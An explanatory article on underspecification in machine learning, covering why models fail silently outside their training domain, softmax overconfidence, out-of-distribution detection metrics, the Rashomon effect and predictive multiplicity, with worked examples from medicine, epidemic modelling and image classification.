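# Underspecification in machine learning, and why models give no warning when used outside their domain

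## What testing a model establishes, and what it leaves open

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer collects inputs with their correct answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", and a training program adjusts a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs match those answers. The model's domain is the range of inputs and conditions for which its developers trained and tested it, and usually nothing in the software confines the model to that range. A hospital can run a child's X-ray through a model built for adults and get a result in the usual format, with the usual percentage beside it.

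Out-of-domain use means applying a model to inputs or conditions outside its domain, whether or not anyone notices. If the model's answer is then wrong and nothing in the output shows it, the failure is silent. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a diagnostic model that classifies with high confidence the cases it should pass to a doctor. Ten years later, researchers still disagree about what causes such failures and whether any change to a model could make it give a warning.

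### How developers train and test a model

The standard procedure fits into a few symbols, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set them out. Developers first choose a model class F, meaning all the functions that a given design can express. For a neural network that is one function for every setting of its adjustable numbers, the weights. They then gather training data, pairs of an input x and a correct answer y, which they treat as random draws from a source P, the training distribution. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a price on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What the developers want to make small is the risk, the expected loss over everything that P could produce:

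R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has all the data that P could produce. The training program instead returns a function from F with a low empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n examples at hand.

The average loss on the training examples usually understates the model's error, because the program chose the function to fit those examples. Developers therefore set some examples aside at random before training and measure the finished model on them, which is called the held-out test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the whole field as depending on this "one simple trick". Because the held-out examples played no part in choosing the function, measuring its error on them amounts to estimating a mean, as the *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains.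 If the loss on each example is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so 10,000 examples give a 95% margin of at most about 1.96 × 0.5 / √10,000, or one percentage point. 1cademy's *Sample Complexity for Error Estimation*, a study note on the same textbook, gives the same figure.

D'Amour and colleagues call the result a contract, meaning a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. Because the guarantee is only aggregate, a model with a 2% error rate may make all of its errors on one rare kind of patient. The larger limitation is that the guarantee does not cover data from any other source. Collecting more held-out examples from P only narrows the margin of error for performance on P.

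Whatever tests a developer runs, any claim about how a model will perform on a new source of data rests on some assumption about how that source resembles the old one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example in which the photographs stay the same but every label flips, so that cats now count as dogs. Neither the old test data nor any number of new, unlabeled photographs would reveal the change.

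Even in arithmetic, a perfect score on randomly held-out examples does not establish that a model has learned the general procedure. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) concerns very small language models that learn to add two-digit numbers. Column addition breaks down into local rules (two digits and a carry go in, one digit and a carry come out), and the two-digit sums contain every such rule. A baseline that only reconstructed these rules scored perfectly when a random fifth of the sums was held out, but failed when the researchers withheld whole structures, such as chains of carries. The language models failed at three-digit sums, although the two-digit data was not missing any local rule.

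### Faulty models, changed worlds and misplaced use

Reports of AI failures tend to run together three situations that call for different remedies.

A held-out test does not catch a flaw that was in the data from the start, because the random split puts the same flaw into both halves. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a model meant to predict which intensive-care patients will die. If developers train it naively on the whole record, it learns from the moment when staff turn off the ventilator, which is useless as a prediction. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup its authors encountered that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without detecting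 any disease.

In other cases the world changes after a model is put into use. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems to alert staff to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the hospital deactivated the model in April 2020, after COVID-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Nurses had complained of too many alerts, but the software gave no indication that anything had changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients triggering an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

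Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Such software may also have performed poorly in normal times. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a proprietary sepsis tool that did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients received treatment or tests. Still, the patients did change, and other hospital data also show this. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, which studies models that predict death around the time of surgery, reports that the mix of patients shifted abruptly towards urgent cases in the first wave and partly shifted back some months later.

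A model can perform badly outside its domain even when it has no defect and the population it was built for has not changed. One that works well on adults, for example, may do badly on a four-year-old. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies in which researchers used adult imaging tools on children without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance. For lung nodules, sensitivity (the share of real nodules that a tool finds) was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. Some of the studies used the same children's images, so they are not 20 independent confirmations, but the overall drop in performance is clear.

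Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained classifiers for an enlarged heart on four sets of mostly adult chest X-rays, then tested them on healthy adults and children. False alarms showed no consistent trend with age among the adults, but among children under 11 they were more common the younger the child was (the correlation with age was −0.93). Matching the contrast of the children's images to that of the adult images did not fix the problem, and retraining on more adults presumably would not have either. The remedy is to train on children, or for someone to notice that the patient is a child. Hua and colleagues report that only 17% of the medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are labelled for use in children. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, by four professional societies in radiology and neighbouring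 fields, accordingly advises users to read what regulators cleared a tool for.

### Why the output looks normal

Ordinary software stops with an error message when an input fails a check that a programmer has written. A typical imaging model comes with a check that the file has the right size and format. A child's X-ray passes this check even if the model was trained only on adults, and the model then produces an output, as it would for any grid of numbers of the right size.

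A classifier's output has to come from a fixed list of answers. Traditional methods assume a closed world, in which every input belongs to one of the classes in the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a fox. Because its list includes neither "fox" nor "something else", it has to label the fox a cat or a dog.

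The percentage comes from a last step called the softmax. A neural network first produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that any set of scores turns into positive numbers that sum to one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of a cat-dog classifier that meets an aeroplane. Suppose that pointed outlines raise the score for "cat", because ears did so in the training photographs, and that wings and a tail fin have the same effect. Say the scores are 6 for cat and 1 for dog. Then

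p(cat) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) = 403.4 / (403.4 + 2.7) = 0.993.

The classifier outputs "cat, 99.3%" for an input that is not a cat. Every step has run correctly, and the arithmetic is the same as for a real cat with the same scores.

The softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of −44 and −49 would also give 99.3%. If the network gave an aeroplane very low scores for both animals, the probabilities would not show this.

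The rules of probability show what the figure can mean. For a picture x,

P(cat | x) = P(cat | x, and x is a cat or a dog) × P(x is a cat or a dog).

The softmax output estimates only the first factor. Every training photograph showed a cat or a dog, so the second factor was always 1 and nothing in training required the model to estimate it. For the aeroplane, the second factor is practically zero. The 99.3% therefore means "cat rather than dog", not "this is a cat or a dog", and even in that sense it is reliable only for pictures like those in the training data. An output of 50% would not mean "neither", because a blurred photograph of a small pet could produce the same number.

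Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier for handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. For letters in printed typefaces, the average was 92%.

### Kinds of shift, and how to score a detector

Statisticians classify the differences between a training source and a later one by what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation from input to correct answer stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. Under label shift, the frequency of the answers changes but the inputs typical of each answer do not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning adds concept shift, where the relation between input and answer changes, as when doctors revise the criteria for a mental illness. The sepsis case is an example of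 concept shift if Finlayson and colleagues are right about fever. The aeroplane fits none of these categories because its correct answer is missing from the list of possible answers, which Li and colleagues call semantic shift.

Identifying the type of shift matters because some types have a known repair. For covariate shift, developers can weight each training example by the frequency of similar inputs in the new source divided by their frequency in the old one. This method fails when the new source contains inputs that the old one could never have produced, because the weight then requires dividing by zero. Much out-of-domain use involves such inputs.

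A warning would still help where repair is impossible. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a source other than the training distribution. An OOD detector gives each input a score and uses a threshold to classify it as familiar or unfamiliar. A simple detector flags every picture whose top softmax probability is below 90%. It would not flag the aeroplane, whose top probability is at least 90%.

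A common measure of such detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three familiar pictures have strangeness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when the probabilities themselves are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 0.90 on the random noise that drew 91% confidence, because the model was mostly more confident on real digits.

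FPR@95 (the false positive rate at 95%) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector passes when its threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar ones; lower is better. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a detector using the top softmax probability averages an FPR@95 of 57.14% over five sets of unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.8155. Although that AUROC seems respectable, the detector passes more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar, on average.

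Papers differ in which group they call "positive", so readers comparing them need to check. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the word for familiar inputs, while *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, uses it for unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is the same either way. Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are, though their rarity can determine whether a detector is usable in practice. If 100 images in 100,000 were unfamiliar, the softmax detector at the threshold just described would catch about 43 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

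It remains to explain why models fail outside their domain and where a warning could come from. The intensive-care model failed because of its data, and any accurate model of those data would share the flaw. But *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D’Amour and Heller, 2021) argues that a procedure with no such defect can also return a model that fails in use, because many candidate models score equally well on the held-out test. A warning could come from the model's own scores, a comparison with other models, the incoming data, or the people who decide where the model runs. The cause of a failure limits which of these sources can help. For example, a model's outputs can't help distinguish an aeroplane from a cat if training never gave the model any way to tell them apart.

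## The view that training leaves the choice of model open

Faulty training data explain some failures, such as that of the intensive-care model, but D'Amour and colleagues argue that they do not explain them all. Even when the data are adequate and the design is capable of a good model, they say, training may return a worse one because nothing in the procedure favours the good one. They call such a procedure underspecified.

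### More unknowns than equations

D'Amour and colleagues compare training to solving a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has infinitely many solutions.

Suppose a greenhouse owner wants to predict daily water use from two thermometers that hang side by side. The model predicts w₁t₁ + w₂t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the readings and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. The thermometers have always agreed, and water use in litres has always been twice the temperature, so every record gives the same equation, w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (7, −5) all fit the records perfectly. They also fit the held-out records perfectly, because the thermometers agree there too. If the second thermometer then breaks and reads 0 while the first reads 20, the four models predict 40, 0, 20 and 140 litres.

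Another thousand records of the same kind would not help, since each one repeats the equation. The standard training method, gradient descent, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Because the two readings are always equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while training that starts from (6, 0) ends at (4, −2). The data determine only the sum of the weights, so the model's prediction when a thermometer breaks depends on the starting weights.

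### The near-optimal set

In the notation of the previous section, F is the class of functions a design can express, P is the training distribution and R(f) is the expected loss of f on data from P. The near-optimal set contains every model that the procedure could return with a risk close to the lowest available:

F* = { f in F : the procedure can return f, and R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }.

D'Amour and colleagues say only that the models have "similar" risk. The tolerance ε makes this precise, and might be half a percentage point of error. A procedure is underspecified if F* contains many distinct models. This is harmless if the models have different weights but compute the same function, as many settings of the weights do. It matters when two models f and g in F* have nearly equal risk on P but very different risk on the source where someone will use them.

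Training reduces the average loss on examples from P, and the held-out test measures the average loss on other examples from P. Both quantities are about equal for every member of F*, so neither gives a reason to return one member over another. The choice therefore depends on other things, such as the initial weights, the order in which the program reads the examples, or when it stops. Developers usually leave the first two to a random-number generator, whose starting number is the seed. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the procedure returns an arbitrary member of F*, even if the set contains one that would behave exactly as required.

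"Arbitrary" here means that whatever decides the outcome has no connection with what the developer needs. The members need not be equally likely, since a greenhouse model that starts from (0, 0) will end at (1, 1) every time. Someone who thinks that training has a helpful built-in preference, say for simple rules, should dispute this step of the argument.

In the 2022 published version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. Underspecification is therefore a property of the procedure, and a developer can reduce it without changing the network's design by adding a requirement that the held-out test does not impose. D'Amour and colleagues call a check of such a requirement a stress test. A stress test can measure accuracy separately for each subgroup or on deliberately altered data, such as pixelated photographs. It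 can also compare inputs that differ in only one respect, to see whether the output changes when it should not.

A stress test can be a single record. If the owner moved the thermometers apart and recorded readings of 20 and 10 when 40 litres were used, that record would single out the weights (2, 0). *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises this as the minimal stress test that decides between two candidate models.

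D'Amour and colleagues call the rival explanation a structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may know things that aren't visible in the photograph, so the most accurate model of those photographs has to use the ink. In that case no model in F* is sound, and the developer has to give up some held-out accuracy to get a model that ignores the ink.

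If a model's failure is structural, a second training run with a new seed should produce the same defect. If the training procedure is underspecified, repeated runs should perform differently on a stress test, and a model that passes can be at least as accurate on held-out data as one that fails. D'Amour and colleagues report such differences between runs in every real application they examined.

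### Forecasting an epidemic from early case counts

It is easy to blame a bad forecast on a bad model. D'Amour and colleagues rule this out in a simulated epidemic by generating the data from the same equations that they then fit. The equations are the standard SIR model, which divides a population of N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S
dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D
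dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on when everyone else is susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The task is to find β and D from the number of infected people in the first weeks, then predict the rest of the epidemic.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine only that rate. A rate of 0.2 a day could come from a disease that passes quickly between people who recover within a day (β = 1.2, D = 1), or from one that passes slowly between people who stay infectious for almost three weeks (β = 0.25, D = 20).

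These two diseases have very different peaks. Write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares of the population, and let R = βD, the average number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. (This R is a number and has nothing to do with the recovered group or with risk.) Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(Rs).

Integrating from the start, where s is about 1 and i about 0, gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R. Infections stop rising when s has fallen to 1/R, because each case then causes exactly one more. Putting s = 1/R into the formula gives the peak:

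i_max = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

The table shows this for three settings with the same early growth, in a population of one million with ten people infected on day 0.

| D (days) | β (per day) | Growth rate β − 1/D | R = βD | Infected on day 20 | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | about 536 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | about 545 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | about 546 | 48% |

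After twenty days the three curves are within 2% of one another, yet the third curve's peak is more than thirty times as high as the first's. A forecaster could not detect this problem from the fit, because all three settings reproduce the observed counts about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D. When they drew that value from a different probability distribution, the spread of forecasts changed.

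More data would eventually show which values are right, since the curves separate once many people have been infected, but a hospital needs its forecast before then. Epidemiologists therefore use outside knowledge, narrowing down D with studies of how long patients carry the virus and β with surveys of who meets whom. This works because both numbers have a meaning that someone can investigate separately, whereas most of the millions of weights in a neural network do not.

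### Equal error with different weaknesses

When a network has more adjustable weights than training examples, many settings of the weights can fit the examples exactly. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network for which they can calculate the consequences. Its formula is

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx).

The matrix W turns an input x into N intermediate numbers, σ replaces the negative ones with zero, and θ holds the weights that combine the results into a prediction. The program draws W at random and never changes it, so training adjusts only θ. The correct answer is a linear function of the input.

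If N is at least as large as the number of examples, infinitely many values of θ fit all the examples exactly. The procedure chooses the θ with the smallest overall size, which is also the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. This fixes θ, so only W is arbitrary.

D'Amour and colleagues then let the number of examples, the number of intermediate units and the length of the inputs grow in fixed proportion. In that limit, any two random draws of W produce models with indistinguishable error on the training distribution, but the two functions are almost as different as functions with that error can be. To show this, the researchers pick one model and compute a shift designed to raise its error. The shift is a fixed vector, small compared with the inputs, that they add to every test input. It roughly triples that model's error but barely changes the error of a model with an independently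 drawn W. Simulations with inputs of 80 numbers matched the calculation.

So two models can get the same score on a held-out test even when one has a weakness that the other lacks. Preferring small weights can help a model on familiar data, but it does not prevent this, because every model that the procedure returns is vulnerable in some direction, and the random draw of W determines which direction. However, the researchers needed to know W to compute the harmful shift, and the differences that a new hospital scanner introduces are not designed to harm a particular model. The calculation does not show how often an ordinary change of conditions would shift the data in a direction that harms the model. D'Amour and colleagues rely on their experiments to argue that something similar happens in real systems.

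### Training data that fit two rules

Some experiments on underspecification use the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few rules. For example, the hours on a clock face form a group under addition. Two groups of the same size can have tables that agree in many places. Researchers chose pairs of such groups and trained small neural networks only on the entries where both tables agreed, so a network could fit the training data perfectly by learning either table.

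In the largest run, they trained 10,000 networks on the entries where the tables of two 24-element groups, S₄ and A₄ × Z₂, agree. About 6.5% of the networks learned the whole table of S₄ and 0.5% learned that of A₄ × Z₂. The other 93% learned neither, and their answers to the missing entries varied and were generally not a mixture of the two tables. In a smaller run of 100 networks, on groups of 120 elements whose tables agree on 55% of entries, about 4% learned one group's table, 6% learned the other's and 90% learned neither. Only the initial weights were random in that training.

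A held-out test would not have revealed this. Networks trained on a random 60% of the shared entries always got the other 40% right, regardless of their answers on the rest of the table.

To test whether training prefers simple rules, the researchers also recorded each finished network's training loss, the overall size of its weights, and its local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex the solution is (lower means simpler). All three partly predicted which table a network had learned. Networks that had learned S₄ tended to have lower values than those that had learned A₄ × Z₂, which fits with S₄ being the more common result. But many networks with a low loss and a low coefficient had learned neither table, so low values did not show that a network had learned either one. The loss and the coefficient were also so closely correlated that the researchers could not tell which of them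 mattered.

The researchers also found no measure of the groups' own complexity that predicted the outcome for every pair. In one pair, a × b always equalled b × a in the first group but not in the second, and networks only ever learned the first. This looks like a preference for simplicity, but it may be a coincidence. There does seem to be some preference, since 6.5% against 0.5% is far from even, but it is too weak and too poorly understood for a developer to rely on.

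The researchers also took networks that had already learned the whole table of the 120-element group S₅ and continued training them on the shared entries alone. About 7% of them began to get some of the other entries wrong while still getting every shared entry right. Further training can therefore make a network lose a complete rule if the training data do not constrain it to keep that rule.

The same data can leave the choice of model open for one network design and not for another. A classifier trained on strings of brackets might accept every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only strings in which the brackets nest properly. The string ")(" passes the first rule and fails the second. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a task that a model can solve either by counting or by a hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads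 a sequence one item at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the type used in today's language models, learned different rules depending on the seed and the training settings. One would expect this difference between designs if underspecification is a property of the whole procedure.

### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew about the problem long before neural networks became common. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) called the existence of many different models with about the same, lowest error the Rashomon effect. The name comes from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman's example is a search for the best equation that predicts an outcome from five of thirty variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. He gives three equations whose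 errors could lie within 1% of one another, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. A scientist asking which variables matter would get a different answer from each equation.

Breiman had also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, each time with new random initial weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) says he noticed this only after finishing the 2020 study, which repeated the experiment on a far larger scale.

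Breiman worried about explanation, because if many models fit the data equally well, nobody should treat the inner workings of one of them as a description of nature. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a statistician could not determine from the data which of the models had generated them. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) reports a search for models of METABRIC, a collection of genetic data on breast cancer. The search found three accurate models whose most important genes did not overlap with those in ten ordinary training runs. Agreement among ten runs on the important genes would thus be weak evidence that only those genes could support an accurate model.

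D'Amour is concerned with how models behave, so his worry applies even when nobody wants an explanation. A bank or a hospital may not care which variables its model uses until conditions change and the variables are no longer correlated. D'Amour thinks the problem grew as models became more accurate, because developers gained accuracy by searching ever larger classes of functions. He writes that one might have expected it to shrink, because a model that imitates nature closely might have to work as nature does.

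Breiman proposed averaging many of the competing models, and developers still do this because it often improves accuracy. D'Amour objects that an average of contradictory models is not necessarily right. The greenhouse weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), which fits the old records just as well but is still wrong if only the first thermometer matters. Averaging the highest and lowest epidemic forecasts gives a peak of about 25%, which neither disease would produce. D'Amour adds that averaging improved results on some stress tests, but where models varied widely, the average could do worse than the best single model.

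### Measuring disagreement among equally good models

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned the Rashomon effect into something one can count. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if models with nearly the same error give conflicting predictions for the same individuals. Take a baseline classifier h₀ and let S_ε be the set of all classifiers in the class whose error is at most ε higher. The ambiguity is the share of the n individuals for whom at least one member of that set contradicts the baseline:

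ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S_ε of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if one switched from the baseline to a single other member of the set.

Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, but four different classifiers each get three right and fail on a different one, so each has an error of 25%. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. Each of the 100 people receives conflicting predictions from the four classifiers, so the ambiguity is 100%.

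*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to models that output probabilities, by counting the people whose estimated risk changes by more than a set amount. It also interprets ambiguity as the share of cases that would get no prediction if a system declined to predict wherever competing models conflict.

Accuracy limits the discrepancy. Two classifiers can only disagree about a person if at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than their errors added together. With a baseline error of R(h₀), this gives Marx and colleagues' bound:

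discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε.

The bound holds only for the data on which R(h₀) is measured. On the greenhouse records, every near-optimal model has zero error, so discrepancy and ambiguity are both zero, yet the models' predictions differ as soon as a thermometer breaks. Low ambiguity on held-out data therefore does not show that near-optimal models will behave alike elsewhere, although high ambiguity does show that some of them behave differently.

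Marx and colleagues studied linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested, using the COMPAS data compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. For each person, they computed the most accurate classifier that would reverse that person's prediction and checked whether its error was within one percentage point of the best. Ambiguity, the share of people for whom this was possible, was 44%. Discrepancy, the share of predictions that could change by switching to a single competing model, was 17%. When they instead trained 1,100 classifiers by varying only the strength of two standard penalties, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A developer who retrains a model a few times and sees little disagreement may therefore have missed equally acceptable models that disagree more.

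The variety of the models seems to matter more than their number. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small sets of models closely approximated the ambiguity of a set of about two million. The models in the small sets differed in their training data as well as their settings, whereas Marx and colleagues' 1,100 classifiers differed only in the penalties.

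Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, asked which sources of randomness in training matter most. They varied the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout (which switches off randomly chosen units during training), first separately and then all together, and trained 100 networks for each condition. They defined ambiguity as the share of held-out inputs on which at least two near-optimal networks disagree.

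On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Ambiguity still reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity was typically below 20%. Adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so these figures do not describe a typical pair. For example, two networks that are each wrong on 14% of the photographs can disagree on at most 28% of them.

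On three datasets of numerical measurements, networks with different initial weights varied more in accuracy, so fewer qualified as near-optimal, but those that did disagreed more with each other. Changing the order of examples or the dropout pattern generally gave larger near-optimal sets with less disagreement. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ. On the two image datasets, the effects of these three changes were harder to tell apart. Apicella and colleagues used a different type of network for images, so they could not determine whether the data or the network caused this.

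Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, built similar sets from language models. For each task they kept 100 fine-tuned versions whose error was within three percentage points of the best. Each task's versions started from the same pretrained model, so the seed could affect only the last stage of training. They warn that models can all agree and be wrong, which limits the use of disagreement as a warning.

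Some evidence suggests the problem can be milder in practice than these measurements imply. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether people released from prisons in Catalonia would return to prison for a new offence. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The weight on each factor varied considerably between models, so near-identical formulas don't fully explain the agreement.

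Part of the contrast with Marx and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. If all the models agree on nearly 70% of people, the ambiguity is a little over 30%, which is not so far from 44%. Singh and Castillo also required their models to have similar error rates across groups and never to lower a person's risk score for an unfavourable factor. They suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement, which would fit D'Amour's advice to build knowledge of the problem into the procedure. The more immediate reason for the agreement was that the models made most of their mistakes on the same people.

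## Do equally accurate models fail differently or alike?

Singh and Castillo's 78 models agreed partly because they made their mistakes on the same people, but all of those people came from the prison system that supplied the training data. Researchers disagree about whether equally accurate models also fail alike on data from a new source. Comparing such models could expose a failure only if they fail differently.

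### Three explanations

The structural explanation is that a misleading cue helps predict the label in the training data, so every model that scores well uses it. The usual example is the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes another, from a set of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on it could miss undiagnosed patients.

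If the problem is underspecification, the data allow some models to use a particular cue and equally accurate ones to ignore it, so the models fail differently. Other researchers argue that the choice among equally accurate models hardly matters on average, because a model's accuracy on data from a new source closely follows its held-out accuracy. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

A small calculation shows what would make each explanation true. Suppose a model estimates the width of a skin lesion from two measurements, the visible outline and the ring of ink around it. Each equals the true width plus an independent random error, with variance a for the outline and b for the ink. The model predicts (1 − w) × outline + w × ink, where w is the weight on the ink, so its mean squared error is

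(1 − w)²a + w²b.

At the hospital that supplied the training data, doctors draw the ink marks carefully, so a = 1 and b = 0.25. At a second hospital, the outlines are just as clear, so a is still 1, but doctors draw the ink marks carelessly, so b = 4.

| Weight on the ink, w | Error at the first hospital | Error at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
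| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

In the structural case, the best weight at the first hospital is 0.8, and with enough data training will reach it from any random seed, so all good models share the fault.

Now suppose that both measurements were exact at the first hospital, so a = b = 0. Every weight gives zero held-out error there, so the problem is underspecified. If only the ink gets worse at the second hospital, the error there is 4w², which ranges from 0 to 4 depending on where training started.

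Finally, suppose both variances are four times as large at the second hospital as at the first. Every model's error there is then four times its held-out error, so the models keep their ranking, as accuracy on the line would predict. A real photograph contains thousands of features, so all three situations can occur in one dataset.

Shortcut learning is reliance on misleading cues, and some shortcuts are very widely shared. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) tested models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare image classifiers. Adding a transparent watermark to the test photographs made every model tested more likely to answer "carton", from ResNet-50, a standard older network, to large recent ones. Accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points on average, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

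Models can share a shortcut even when the data doesn't require it. Standard training may easily produce models that use the watermark, even if a model that didn't use it would be just as accurate. ResNet-50 also lost two and a half times as much accuracy as the average model, so the models relied on the watermark to different degrees.

### Retraining the same image classifier

Nobody can list every member of a large network's near-optimal set, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They trained the same network several times, changing only a small detail such as the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they stress-tested each copy and looked for a large spread in the results that the held-out scores did not predict and that reflected systematic differences between the copies rather than chance.

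The experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It also used BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network already trained on another big image collection, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet 30 separate times. One stress test, ImageNet-C, adds digital corruptions to ImageNet's own test photographs, here at the highest severity. The other, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

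| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies is more than twenty times as large on pixelated photographs as on unaltered ones. Chance would produce a spread of at most about 0.2 percentage points on a test of 50,000 photographs, so the seed clearly matters for pixelated ones. Held-out accuracy did not predict which copies would be most accurate on corrupted photographs, since every correlation was compatible with zero.

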